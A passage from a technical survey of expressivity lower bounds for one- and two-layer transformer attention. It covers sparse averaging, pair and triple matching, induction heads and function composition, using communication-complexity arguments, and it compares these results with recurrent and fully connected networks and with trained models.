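The lower bound comes from set disjointness, using the short protocol in which Alice sends only the reading token's vectors. Alice and Bob each hold a subset of {1, …, q}, written as bit strings a and b. The input has q pairs of tokens, with pair i at positions 2i − 1 and 2i, followed by the reading token at position 2q + 1.

Alice writes the reading token's list. From pair i, she picks position 2i if i is in her set and position 2i − 1 if it is not. Bob writes the stored numbers, putting −1 at every odd position. At position 2i he puts 2bᵢ − 1, which is +1 if i is in his set and −1 if it is not. The list therefore points to a +1 only for elements in both sets. If the sets share s elements, the correct average is −1 + 2s/q.

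Take q = 4, a = (1, 0, 1, 0) and b = (0, 1, 1, 0).

| Element | In Alice's set | In Bob's set | Position that Alice lists | Number stored there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | no | yes | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 6 | +1 |
| 4 | no | no | 7 | −1 |

Alice's list is {2, 3, 6, 7} and the average is −0.5. Disjoint sets would give −1, so the sets meet.

Sanford and colleagues' proof contains an indexing slip. Both the main text and the appendix put Bob's variable number at odd positions (2i − 1 in the main text), although Alice marks her elements with even ones. In the main text's version, the average therefore counts the elements that Bob has and Alice lacks. The slip does not show in the example above because there is exactly one such element and the average is −0.5 either way. But if both sets are {1, 3}, the average is −1 even though the sets share two elements. Using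 even positions repairs the proof and leaves the theorem unchanged.

Alice's message takes at most 3dp bits, and disjointness on q elements needs q bits, so 3dp must be at least about q. With q = 4, the allowed error of 1/(2q) is 0.125, so Bob sees at most −0.875 if the sets are disjoint and at least −0.625 if they intersect. The argument uses only 2q + 1 tokens, so the input length n does not appear in the bound.

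The theorem concerns a single head. With H heads, the bound applies to the size product, so each head can be small. For example, eight heads can split a list of 32 positions and average four each, and dividing the sum of their outputs by eight gives the correct average.

Splitting the work in this way can also be necessary when the output is not an average. *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average with an arbitrary function of the q listed vectors. For an example in which the correct output depends on the squared lengths of those vectors, the paper proves that a model with H heads has a mean squared error of at least 1 − (q + r)H/(qr), even if the query and key matrices are unrestricted. For q = 4 and r = 100, the bound is 0.74 with one head and 0.22 with three. This model has no MLP before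 the attention step. With such an MLP, the values could hold the squared lengths, and one head could average them.

### How tight the bounds are

Sanford and colleagues describe their finite-precision construction as optimal up to factors logarithmic in q and doubly logarithmic in n. The disjointness bound alone does not quite justify this, because the construction has dp of order q log n × log(q log n) and the lower bound is of order q, so a full factor of log n remains between them.

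A simple count removes most of that factor. The reading token's list can affect the head's output only through the token's query, key and value, which hold at most 3dp bits. Suppose two different lists produced the same bits, and the input had +1 at a position only on the first list, −1 at a position only on the second, and 0 everywhere else. The correct averages would be 1/q and −1/q, but the head would return the same output for both lists, so it would be off by at least 1/q for one of them. Every list therefore needs its own pattern of bits, and 3dp must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of lists. For q = 100 and a million tokens, this gives about 1,470 bits, compared with 100 from disjointness.

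The count relies on the list reaching the final MLP only through the head. Real transformers have residual connections, which add a token's old vector to the output of the attention step, so the list might also reach the MLP that way. The disjointness proof still works with residual connections, because Bob can send the head's output back to Alice using another dp bits, and she can apply the MLP.

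Sanford and colleagues use a geometric argument to prove a bound that holds even with unlimited precision, but only for heads in which each key depends only on the token's position, each query depends only on the list and the position, and the values are the data vectors themselves. For these heads, d must be at least about q(1 − C log q / log n) for some constant C. Hyperplanes in d dimensions can separate only about n^(d+1) different subsets of the n keys from the rest, while there are at least (n/q)^q lists to separate.

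Radon's theorem gives a sharper bound for the same heads. Any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls, the smallest convex regions that contain them, overlap. A query's score at a point in the overlap is a weighted average of the scores in either group, so no query can score every point in one group above every point in the other. If d is less than 2q, the smaller group has at most q members. A list that contains this group and none of the other then has no working query, and such a list exists if n is at least 3q. The curve construction has exactly 2q key coordinates, so 2q is the exact threshold for these heads.

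Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, apply the same two facts about polytopes to a language model's output layer, which also scores items, here the V tokens of the vocabulary, by dot products and applies a softmax. They show that a final vector with 2k coordinates can represent every next-token distribution that is uniform over k tokens. If the rest of the network can produce that vector only approximately, their construction needs an extra factor of log(V/k), much as finite precision adds log n in the attention head.

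The arguments give very different limits for the same head. The table takes d = 64 and p = 16, with a million tokens.

| Argument | Largest q that it leaves possible | Heads that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Disjointness | 3,072 | any single head, with any MLPs before and after it |
| Counting lists | 227 | the same, if the list reaches the final MLP only through the head |
| Geometry | 32 | keys fixed by position and values equal to the data, at any precision |

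At 16 bits, the limit for the heads in the last row is probably below 32, because keys on the curve would need far more precision. It is unclear what a head with more flexible keys can do. Sanford and colleagues leave open whether the geometric bound extends to all heads with unlimited precision. The bound cannot extend to models with an unlimited MLP after the attention step if the data come from a finite set, because a few numbers with unlimited digits could hold the whole input.

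### Recurrent and fully connected networks

Sanford and colleagues chose sparse averaging partly because older designs need much more capacity for it. A recurrent network needs at least (n − 1)/2 bits of memory, even for q = 1 and r = 1. In the proof, Alice writes +1 or −1 at each early token according to her set, and Bob writes a one-position list at each later token. Alice runs the network on her half and sends its memory to Bob, who continues the run on his half and looks for a negative output, which reveals a shared element.

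Sanford and colleagues also have a shorter proof, from Hsu's talk, that uses the index problem. It puts one bit in each of the first n − 1 tokens and a single position in the last token's list, and shows that the memory needs n − 1 bits. The longer proof also covers networks that read the input several times or in both directions.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove a similar result without counting bits. They assume that a small change in the network's memory cannot change its output too abruptly. The number of memory coordinates must then grow nearly in proportion to n, unless the weights are enormous. This holds for average error on random data as well as for the worst input. The task is hard for a recurrent network because each token has its own list. When all tokens share one list and each token carries a copy of it, the network can tell which vectors to store as it reads them. Mousavi-Hosseini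 and colleagues prove that it can learn this version from a number of samples that barely depends on n.

A fully connected network reads the whole input as one long vector. Sanford and colleagues prove that its first layer must have width at least nr/2 if q is at most n/2. A narrower layer loses some direction in the data, so it gives the same output for two opposite settings of the vectors, z and −z. They choose lists that each contain one position where z and −z differ and q − 1 positions where both are zero. The correct averages then differ by 2/q at some token, so the network must be off by at least 1/q on one of the two inputs. With n = 2,048 tokens and r = 128 coordinates per vector, the required width is 131,072.

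This width is not directly comparable with a head's embedding dimension, though. A head computes a key of d coordinates for each of the n tokens, so the layer also handles about nd numbers. The layer needs fewer weights because it applies the same matrices to every token.

Wang and colleagues extend the fully connected bound from the worst input to the average over random inputs. Using a version of the task with one list per input, they prove that any fully connected network whose first layer is narrower than nr has an expected squared error of at least (n − q)/(nq(n − 1)). This bound is weak. For n = 200, q = 3 and r = 5, it is about 0.0017, while a model that always outputs zero has an error of about 1.67. The bound therefore doesn't rule out that a slightly too narrow network could be right almost all of the time.

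### What trained models learned

For a small experiment in an appendix to the 2023 paper, Sanford and colleagues generated 1,000 training and testing examples of 20 tokens each, with q = 3 and data vectors of four coordinates. Each position had a random code of seven coordinates. Each token contained its data vector, its own position's code and the codes of the three positions it listed, 32 numbers in all. This task is easier than the one in the theorems, where the MLP has to turn position numbers into suitable codes.

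They trained three models:

- one attention head with d = 100
- a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 256 units
- an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with two layers and a hidden state of 800 numbers

In five runs from random starting weights, only the attention head did well on the test examples, and this held after small changes to the architectures. After 40,000 training steps, the head's largest attention weights fell on the three listed positions, much as in the construction.

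The lower bounds do not explain why the other two models failed. For this input, they require a first layer of width 40 and a memory of 10 bits, and both models far exceeded those sizes. The experiment is therefore evidence about which solutions each architecture learns from 1,000 examples. Sanford and colleagues conclude that attention can learn the task from vastly fewer samples than the other two models, but the experiment used only one training-set size.

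In later work, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues measured how many samples all three kinds of model needed to reach a fixed test error, with q = 1 and vectors of ten coordinates. As the input grew longer, the fully connected and recurrent networks needed many more samples than the transformer. They also proved that, for a broad class of training methods, a fully connected network of any width needs about nr samples. After S samples, its error is at least 1 − S/(nr), on a scale where always guessing zero gives 1. This is because weight decay keeps the first layer's weights within the span of the training inputs, so directions outside that span don't affect the network's output. For n = 1,000 and r = 10, halving the error takes at least 5,000 samples. The number of samples that a transformer with q heads needs grows only logarithmically with n.

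Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds the solution with random-sign keys. They train a one-layer transformer from all-zero weights, using vectors whose dimension is proportional to r + q log n. The attention scores converge to a growing multiple of the dot product between the list's code and each position's code, as in the solution Sanford and colleagues built by hand. The multiple corresponds to α. The proof simplifies training considerably by assuming that the model trains on the exact expected error rather than a finite sample, that q is a constant, and that each list arrives already encoded as its least-squares query, so the model does not have to learn the look-up table.

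The proof also requires the model to draw new random position codes throughout training. In the experiment with 200 tokens and q = 3, models trained this way also solved the task on longer inputs of 250 to 400 tokens after about 10,000 steps, while the error of models with fixed codes stayed above zero.

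## Pair and triple matching: a task that needs many heads or large embeddings

In sparse averaging, each token contains a list of the positions it must read. In the matching tasks from Sanford and colleagues' 2023 paper, the tokens' values determine which ones belong together. The input is a sequence of n whole numbers x₁, …, xₙ, and sums are taken modulo M, where M is larger than n but at most some fixed power of n.

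In Match2, the output at token i is 1 if some token j satisfies xᵢ + xⱼ = 0 modulo M, and 0 otherwise. In Match3, the output at token i is 1 if two tokens j and k satisfy xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 modulo M. With M = 20, the numbers 3, 17, 8, 9 and 5 give these outputs:

| Number | 3 | 17 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Match3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pair is 3 + 17 and the triple is 3 + 8 + 9.

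One head with d = 3 solves Match2 for every input length n, but one layer cannot solve Match3 unless its size product grows almost in proportion to n. Sanford and colleagues attribute this to attention being a pairwise operation, which handles pairs well but not triples. However, two small layers can solve all the inputs used in their proof, so the proof supports a narrower conclusion.

### One head finds pairs

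The construction turns each number into an angle, θᵢ = 2πxᵢ/M, so that M corresponds to a full turn. Two numbers sum to a multiple of M exactly when the cosine of their combined angle is 1. The addition formula turns this cosine into a dot product:

$$\cos(\theta_i+\theta_j)=\cos\theta_i\cos\theta_j-\sin\theta_i\sin\theta_j$$

The first two coordinates of token i's query are therefore cos θᵢ and sin θᵢ, and those of token j's key are cos θⱼ and −sin θⱼ. The query is also multiplied by a large factor c, which makes the softmax favour the highest scores.

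These two coordinates are not enough, because attention weights always add up to one. A token without a partner would give its weight to the nearest misses, and the head's output would not show that they were misses. Sanford and colleagues therefore add a blank token to the input and a third coordinate that is 1 in every query and in the blank token's key, and 0 in all other keys. The blank token's score is then always c, the same as a perfect partner's. The blank token's value is 0 and every other token's value is 1, so the head returns the share of weight on real tokens.

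For the five numbers above, the scores divided by c are as follows.

| Reading token | 3 | 17 | 8 | 9 | 5 | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.31 | 1 | −0.95 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 1 |
| 8 | −0.95 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.59 | −0.59 | 1 |

The number 3 splits its weight evenly between 17 and the blank token, so the head returns about 1/2. The number 8 puts almost all its weight on the blank token, so the head returns about 0. The output rises with more partners, to 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three.

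A perfect partner has cosine 1, and a sum that is off by one has a cosine only about 20/M² lower, so the factor c must be large enough to separate them. Sanford and colleagues choose c = M² ln(6n), which limits the total weight on non-partners to 1/6. The output is then at least 1/3 for a token with a partner and at most 1/6 for a token without one, so the final MLP can tell them apart. The numbers need precision proportional to log M, so the size product grows only like log n.

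### Why one layer cannot find triples

The lower bound for Match3 comes from set disjointness. Alice and Bob each hold a subset of {1, ..., (n − 1)/2}, and the reading token is the number 0. For each element e, Alice writes e + 1 if e is in her set and 1 otherwise, and Bob writes M − (e + 1) if e is in his set and 1 otherwise. For example, suppose n = 9 and M = 20, Alice holds {1, 3}, and Bob holds {2, 3}.

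| Element | Alice's number | Bob's number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The reading token belongs to a triple because 0 + 4 + 16 = 20. In general, it belongs to a triple exactly when two of the other numbers sum to a multiple of M, and this happens only if the sets share an element:

- Two of Alice's numbers sum to at most n, which is less than M.
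- Two of Bob's numbers for elements in his set sum to more than M and less than 2M.
- The filler 1 would need the partner M − 1, which neither of them ever writes.
- Alice's number for one element and Bob's number for another miss M by the difference between the elements.

The reading token is always 0, so Alice and Bob both know its query. They can simulate the layer with H(d + 1)p bits, but deciding whether their sets are disjoint takes at least (n − 1)/2 bits. The 80-bit layer from the earlier example therefore cannot solve Match3 on 163 tokens, which encode sets of up to 81 elements.

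Sanford and colleagues use their longer protocol to prove that, for some constant c, no one-layer transformer with Hdp ≤ cn/log log n solves Match3 when n is large and M is at least n + 1. The bound is tight up to logarithmic factors because one layer with d slightly above n can copy the entire input to every token.

The proof has a gap, though it is easy to repair. The definition of Match3 does not require the three positions to differ. Since 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, the number 0 always matches itself, and the output at the reading token would be 1 for all sets. The proof works only if the definition requires three different positions.

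Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, exclude 0 from the input for this reason. Their choice of numbers also repairs the proof when repeats count. They set M = 2n − 2 and use 1 as both the reading token and the filler. For element e, Alice's number is 2e and Bob's is M − 1 − 2e. The two other numbers in a triple must sum to M − 1, which is odd, and the only even numbers are those for Alice's elements. Each triple therefore contains exactly one of these even numbers, and for n above 3 its only partner is Bob's number for the same element. Kozachinskiy and colleagues use these numbers to prove that a small layer fails even with unlimited precision, provided its final MLP is also small.

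### Two layers solve the hard inputs

When the reading token is 0, a triple that contains it is just a pair among the other numbers. Sanford and colleagues point out that two layers can solve these inputs with one head each and a constant embedding dimension. The first layer runs Match2 at every token. In the second layer, the reading token attends to any token whose Match2 output is 1. (M should be above n + 1, so that none of the numbers is its own partner.)

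The theorem thus separates transformers of depth one from transformers of depth two. The difficulty it identifies already arises with pairs, and the theorem does not show that triples are hard in general. One layer can find a partner for the reading token's number, but it cannot determine whether any two of the other numbers are partners. If Match2 had a single output for the whole sequence instead of one per token, the same proof would show that it is hard for one layer.

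The two-layer solution works because the first layer can be built for a known reading token. In the full task, all n tokens are reading tokens, each with its own target −xᵢ, so the first layer would have to search for pairs that match all of these targets.

### Neighbouring pairs and local triples

Sanford and colleagues also describe two variants of Match3 that small transformers can solve. In the first, the other two numbers of the triple must be next to each other, so the output at token i is 1 if xᵢ + xⱼ + xⱼ₊₁ = 0 modulo M for some j. Among the five numbers above, only 3 qualifies, because the two numbers that complete its triple, 8 and 9, are neighbours. A transformer with two layers, one head per layer and d = 3 can solve this variant. The first layer adds each number to its right-hand neighbour, and the second runs Match2 between the original numbers and these sums.

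In the second variant, both other numbers must be within K positions of token i. With K = 2, only 8 qualifies, since 3 and 9 are more than two positions apart. This is a case of sparse averaging in which every token lists the 2K + 1 positions around it. The values occupy separate coordinates, so averaging does not mix them, and the final MLP checks all the triples. One head with d proportional to K log n is enough.

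Sanford and colleagues use these variants to explain why language models can handle triples such as subject, verb and object. The three words are usually close together, and a model can also combine two of them first and add the third later. Sanford and colleagues suspect that few practical tasks are fully triple-wise, but offer no data on this and leave the question to linguists and other researchers.

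### Attention that scores pairs of tokens

Another way to solve Match3 is to change the attention step. In third-order attention, each score combines the reading token's query with a key from each of two other tokens, by multiplying the three vectors coordinate by coordinate and summing the results. The softmax runs over all n² pairs, and the value of a pair is the coordinate-wise product of the two tokens' values.

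One such head solves Match3 with d = 5 and a precision proportional to log M. The cosine of three added angles expands into four terms:

$$\cos(a+b+c)=\cos a\cos b\cos c-\cos a\sin b\sin c-\sin a\cos b\sin c-\sin a\sin b\cos c$$

Each term is a product of three factors, one per token, so it takes one coordinate. The fifth coordinate is for the blank token. The rest of the construction is the same as for Match2.

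Clift and colleagues introduced third-order attention in 2019 under the name 2-simplicial attention, though Sanford and colleagues present it as new. Each head computes n³ scores instead of n². Sanford and colleagues regard it mainly as a theoretical device, but note that it could be worth using if standard attention needed more than n heads, dimensions or layers for a task. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) describes an implementation for graphics processors that limits the computation by scoring only pairs within a window.

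Kozachinskiy and colleagues reduce the cost with what they call Strassen attention. Its score is the sum of three ordinary dot products, one for each pair among the three tokens. This is enough for Match3 because the score can be made proportional to

$$-(x_i+x_j+x_k-S)^2$$

and no term in the expansion of this square involves more than two of the numbers. The score is highest for the pair that brings the sum closest to S, and the final MLP checks whether the sum is exactly S. Numbers between 1 and M − 1 can sum only to M or 2M, so two heads are enough, with d = 8.

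Because the scores split into pairwise parts, fast matrix multiplication can compute the whole layer in about n^2.37 steps. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Poly-attention*, point out that this exponent comes from a highly theoretical algorithm, and that practical exponents are about 2.81 or 3. They also prove, under standard complexity-theory assumptions, that no algorithm can compute Strassen attention much faster than matrix multiplication.

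### The conjecture about deeper transformers

Sanford and colleagues conjecture that standard transformers cannot solve Match3 efficiently at any depth, meaning that the product HdpL, where L is the number of layers, would have to grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n. They support the conjecture with a heuristic argument about random inputs with M = n⁴.

In half of these inputs, all the numbers are random, and a triple exists with probability at most 1/n. In the other half, three random positions hold a planted triple, in which the third number is minus the sum of the other two. Any group of tokens that lacks one of the three looks completely random, so a transformer can detect the triple only by combining information about all three numbers.

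Sanford and colleagues then assume that after L layers, each token's vector depends on at most s = HdpL of the input numbers. If these include two of the three planted numbers, one more head can find the third, as in Match2. The probability of this is at most about 3(s/n)² for a given token, so the probability that it happens for at least one of the n tokens is at most about 3s²/n. That is below 10 per cent if s is less than about 0.18√n, which is about 180 for a million tokens.

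This argument assumes that a vector with few bits depends on few inputs, which is not always true. For example, the head that computes parity returns a single number that depends on all n bits. A proof would have to show that combining many inputs in this way does not help to find a triple.

Running time doesn't support the conjecture either, because an ordinary program can solve Match3 in about n² steps and a single standard head already computes n² scores. The program sorts the numbers and then, for each token, scans the sorted list from both ends.

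Sanford and colleagues construct a standard transformer that solves Match3 with one head per layer and dL proportional to n², to show that a polynomial bound would be the right kind. The transformer divides all pairs of positions among its layers. Each layer sends about d/2 pairs to every token, and the MLP at each token checks whether any of them completes a triple.

This is far from the smallest solution, since one layer with d slightly above n is enough, as are about 2n layers with constant d. In the second case, for each position t in turn, one layer copies xₜ to every token, and the next layer runs Match2 with xᵢ + xₜ in place of xᵢ. HdpL therefore never needs to exceed order n log n, and the heuristic argument would rule out only sizes below about √n.

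The conjecture still appears to be open in late 2026. *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention* (August 2026) describes triple detection as separating higher-order attention only from *shallow* standard attention. Progress so far has been on graphs. According to Hsu's talk slides, Sanford and colleagues wanted to prove the conjecture but instead proved a bound at any depth for finding directed 3-cycles, in a transformer with a modified attention step. *Lost in Tokenization* (2026) also simulates several layers between two parties, for 3-cycles in undirected graphs. Simulating a layer at every token doesn't help with Match3 because its input has only n log₂ M bits, whereas a graph on n nodes can hold about n² bits.

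The conjecture also assumes that the input contains only the n numbers and perhaps one blank token. With an extra blank token for each of the roughly n²/2 pairs, two small layers solve Match3. In the first layer, each blank token computes the sum of its pair. In the second, the token for each xᵢ attends to any blank token that holds −xᵢ.

### Trained models

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested a similar use of blank tokens. Their Llama transformer, with 34 million parameters, four layers and six heads, had to decide whether any three tuples of digits in the input summed to zero modulo 10 in every digit. With blank tokens between the input and the answer, it reached 100 per cent accuracy. Models without them failed despite training for five times as many steps, and the gap widened as the inputs grew to 12 tuples.

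The lower bounds don't explain this failure, because one layer can easily deliver the information in 12 short tuples to a token. Pfau and colleagues note that Sanford and colleagues' heuristic implies a model with 10 million parameters could handle up to 10,000 inputs, which they consider unrealistic. They suggest that a realistic limit would have to take learning into account.

The same caution applies to the one-layer experiments of Kozachinskiy and colleagues. They trained standard, third-order and Strassen attention on Match3 with 30 to 35 tokens and M = 37, using two heads and d = 128. Third-order and Strassen attention, which are both triple-wise, were clearly more accurate than standard attention. But at 35 tokens, the disjointness argument shows only that 17 bits are needed, and d was large enough to hold the entire input. The result shows that gradient descent finds the solution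 more easily with triple-wise attention, at least with MLPs of ordinary size.

*Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues, 2025) also varied the depth, using models with only about 1,000 parameters that decided whether 16 numbers contained a triple modulo 64. Standard attention kept performing worse than third-order attention as depth and training data increased. This is what one would expect from the conjecture, but with 16 numbers it is very weak evidence about how the required size grows with n.

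## Induction heads and function composition in one layer

Matching triples of numbers is an artificial task, but similar bounds hold for tasks much closer to what language models do. When a name appears a second time in a text, a good guess for the next word is whatever followed the name the first time. In the induction heads task, the output at each token is the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or a blank symbol if the token is new. In the sequence A B C A D A, for example, the output at the last A is D. The task is named after attention heads that do this, which Elhage and colleagues (2021) and Olsson and colleagues (2022) found to be common and important in trained language models.

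Induction heads and function composition are both easy for two small layers and hard for one, because a single layer cannot use the result of one lookup as the key for another.

### One layer needs a size product proportional to n

In their 2024 note on induction heads, Sanford and colleagues start from the index problem, in which Alice holds k bits and Bob holds a position i. The input uses only the symbols 0, 1 and ?. Its tokens form k pairs and end with the reading token ?, so n = 2k + 1. Bob writes the first token of each pair, which is ? in pair i and 0 in every other pair. Alice writes her bits as the second tokens. For example, if Alice's bits are 1, 0, 0, 1 and Bob's position is 3, the input is 0 1 0 0 ? 0 0 1 ?.

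| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Reading token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's token | 0 | 0 | ? | 0 | ? |
| Alice's token | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

The only earlier question mark is in pair 3, and the token after it is Alice's third bit. A layer that solves the task therefore outputs the bit Bob wants.

Because the reading token is always a question mark, Alice can simulate the layer with a single message of H(d + 1)p bits. The index problem needs k bits, so H(d + 1)p must be at least (n − 1)/2, up to a constant factor from rounding.

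For a layer with 12 heads, d = 64 and p = 16, H(d + 1)p is 12,480 bits. The layer must fail on some input of 24,963 tokens, which encodes 12,481 of Alice's bits. The index problem is also hard on random inputs, so the layer errs on at least one in eight of them once the input reaches about 250,000 tokens.

### Two layers with a constant embedding dimension

With causal attention, two layers with one head each are enough. In the first layer, each token attends to the previous token and copies it.

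| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | D | A |
| Copy of the previous token | none | A | B | C | A | D |

In the second layer, the head compares each token with the stored copies. The last A matches the copies at positions 2 and 5. A small bonus for later positions gives position 5 the higher score, so the head returns the token there, D.

Writing each token as an angle, as in the construction for Match2, can keep d constant. The dot product of two tokens is then the cosine of the difference between their angles, which is 1 only if they match. The position bonuses must stay smaller than the gap in score between a match and the nearest miss. A blank token at the start scores just below a match, so it receives the attention weight when the current token is new. The scaling factors are all powers of the input length and the vocabulary size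 V, so about log n bits per number are enough when V is at most n. Sanford and colleagues give this size for two layers, with H and d constant and p proportional to log n, and credit Bietti and colleagues and their own paper on logarithmic depth. The gap in size between one layer and two is therefore exponential.

The one-layer proof of the lower bound requires that Alice's tokens not depend on Bob's position. The first layer's copying step violates this requirement by putting Bob's mark and Alice's bit into the same token, so the bound no longer applies.

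### Keys and values in the same token

*Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl et al., 2025) isolates this effect. The input is a list of key–value pairs with distinct keys, followed by a target key, and the output is the value paired with the target. If each pair occupies a single token, one layer with one head, d = 4 and precision proportional to log V can do the lookup. Two coordinates encode the key as an angle, and the other two encode the value the same way.

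This construction is sensitive to small errors because, with 1,000 possible keys, a correct match scores only 0.00001 higher than the closest wrong key. Adding a second angle that turns 88 times as fast doubles d and widens the gap to 0.0077.

If the key and its value are in adjacent tokens instead, Hampe and colleagues prove that one layer needs Hdp to be at least a third of V log V. This bound is larger than the one for the three-symbol version because each of the V values can now be any token, which takes log₂ V bits to specify. It is tight up to a constant factor, because one head with d = 2V + 2 can copy the entire input to the last token. Each token's value vector marks only its position, while its attention weight is proportional to one plus the token's number, so the weights encode the content.

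With a second layer, a small transformer can again solve the adjacent version, using one head per layer, d = 7 and precision proportional to log V. The first layer copies each key to the position of its value.

### Composing two functions

Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of many people, then the mothers' professions, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. If g maps a person to their mother and f maps a mother to her profession, the answer is f(g(John)). Peng and colleagues assume that each function has a domain of m elements and m possible values (they write n for m) and that the answer must appear at the token for John.

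The proof uses three parties, Faye, Grace and Xavier. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and all three know x, the person in the question. Faye and Grace may send messages to Xavier but not to each other, and only the bits Faye sends count toward the total. Xavier must then work out f(g(x)).

1. Grace's messages are free, so Xavier learns g(x).
2. There are mᵐ possible functions f. If Faye sends fewer than m log₂ m bits, two different functions lead to the same message.
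3. These two functions differ at some element z. If g(x) = z, Xavier gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one of them.

To simulate the layer, Faye writes the tokens that list f, Grace writes those that list g, and Xavier writes the question. The query depends only on x, so Faye can compute her partial sums and send them in H(d + 1)p bits. One layer therefore fails at function composition whenever H(d + 1)p is less than m log₂ m.

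The table applies this to the layer with 12,480 bits.

| Elements (m) | Bits needed to describe f | Error rate guaranteed by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,966 | none |
| 1,218 | 12,485 | just above 0 |
| 2,000 | 21,932 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 132,877 | 30% |

The layer begins to fail at 1,218 elements. If each fact takes one token, the input then has 2,437 tokens, about a tenth of the length at which the same layer fails on the three-symbol induction task. The input is shorter because each of Faye's entries holds about ten bits, compared with one bit for each of Alice's.

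The error rates come from the bound of R/(3m log₂ m) for uniformly random functions, where R is the number of bits by which Faye's message falls short. On average, R/m bits of each value of f are missing, which is 4.7 of 11 bits when m = 2,000. Peng and colleagues get the bound by applying Fano's inequality, which converts missing information into a minimum probability of error, and simplifying.

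This simplified formula can never exceed one third, and it is loose here. Applying Fano's inequality directly gives a lower bound on the error rate of about 35 per cent at m = 2,000, instead of 14 per cent. The argument cannot give a much higher bound, because Faye could send f exactly for about 1,138 of the 2,000 elements, leaving Xavier to guess on the other 43 per cent.

The bound is also nearly tight for one layer. One small head can look up g(x), and another with d = m can deliver all of f's values, from which the MLP picks the right one. The second head accounts for nearly all of the dimension. It has to carry every value of f because g(x) is not yet available to select one.

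If each fact occupies one token, two layers can solve the task with a constant embedding dimension and about log m bits of precision. The first layer looks up g(x), and the second uses the result to look up f(g(x)). Hampe and colleagues do this kind of lookup with d = 4. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that one small layer with a small MLP fails at composition even with unlimited precision, and Chen and colleagues extend the lower bound to longer chains of functions and more layers.

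### Where the question names its key

Peng and colleagues remark that their proof makes little use of g. The same argument applies to a prompt that lists many people's birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", as long as the answer must appear at the last token. This seems to contradict Bhattamishra and colleagues' result that one small layer can look up the token at a given position.

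The two results differ in where the key is. In the position lookup, the last token specifies the position. In the question about Einstein, the last token is a question mark, so its query cannot depend on Einstein until an earlier layer has moved the name to that token.

Bhattamishra and colleagues' construction works much like the random-sign keys for sparse averaging with q = 1. The correct token scores at least 3/4 and every other token at most 1/4. Multiplying the query by 2 ln(3n), about 16 for 1,000 tokens, gives the correct token at least three quarters of the attention weight.

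A recurrent network needs about n bits of memory to do the same lookup on a sequence of n tokens, so one with 128 memory values of 64 bits each fails once the sequence is longer than 8,192 tokens.

### The link to hallucination

Peng and colleagues propose that one root cause of hallucination in language models is their inability to compose functions. In their first example, taken from another paper, a model gave the wrong birthday for Frédéric Chopin's father, although the prompt stated who the father was and when he was born.

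The theorem does not explain this error. With two facts in the prompt, describing f takes at most a few bits, and even a tiny layer can carry them. The theorem does not explain the errors in the paper's appendix either. Before late January 2024, Peng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard short puzzles. One asked for the age difference between Jan and John, given that Jan was born a year after Nancy and that Nancy is seven years older than John. GPT-4 answered eight years instead of six. The puzzle contains two facts, and the difficulty is in the arithmetic rather than in finding them.

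The three models also had many layers, and Peng and colleagues let them reason step by step, which gives a model more attention steps. They acknowledge that the theorem holds only for a single layer and for domains larger than the layer's parameters, and they call their examples anecdotal. They suspect that deeper models share the weakness, but the theorem is not evidence for this, since two small layers avoid it. The theorem also does not address the many hallucinations about facts that the prompt never stated.

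### Equality, disjointness and brackets

Bhattamishra and colleagues also prove that one layer needs a size proportional to n, up to logarithmic factors, to solve equality and disjointness when each half of the input holds one party's string.

Two layers with two heads, and with d and p proportional to log n, solve both equality and disjointness. In the first layer, each token in the second half copies the token n/2 positions earlier, and the MLP checks whether the two differ (for equality) or are both ones (for disjointness). The second layer averages the results over all tokens, which shows whether any check came out positive.

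The same method works for any task that makes many small checks, each on a few tokens, and then counts how many succeed.

In the bracket task, the input is a string of round and square brackets, and the model must decide whether every bracket closes correctly, with at most two open at once. Bhattamishra and colleagues give Alice the symbols at odd positions and Bob those at even positions, and prove that Alice and Bob must exchange at least n − 1 bits.

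A special case gives a bound half as large. Suppose the string consists of adjacent pairs, with Alice writing every opening bracket and Bob every closing one. The string is correct exactly when Bob's choices of round or square match Alice's in all n/2 pairs. This is the equality problem, so it takes n/2 bits and is hard only for a layer that never makes mistakes.

A recurrent network of constant size can recognise these strings because it only has to remember the types of the two brackets that may be open. One small attention layer cannot recognise them, but it can do lookup, which a small recurrent network cannot.

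The proofs for recurrent networks and attention divide the input differently. A protocol for a recurrent network must give Alice the beginning of the input and Bob the end, and Alice then needs to report only two open brackets. For attention, Alice and Bob may hold alternating symbols. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite an earlier result that two attention layers can also handle brackets of bounded depth.

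### Predicting Markov sequences

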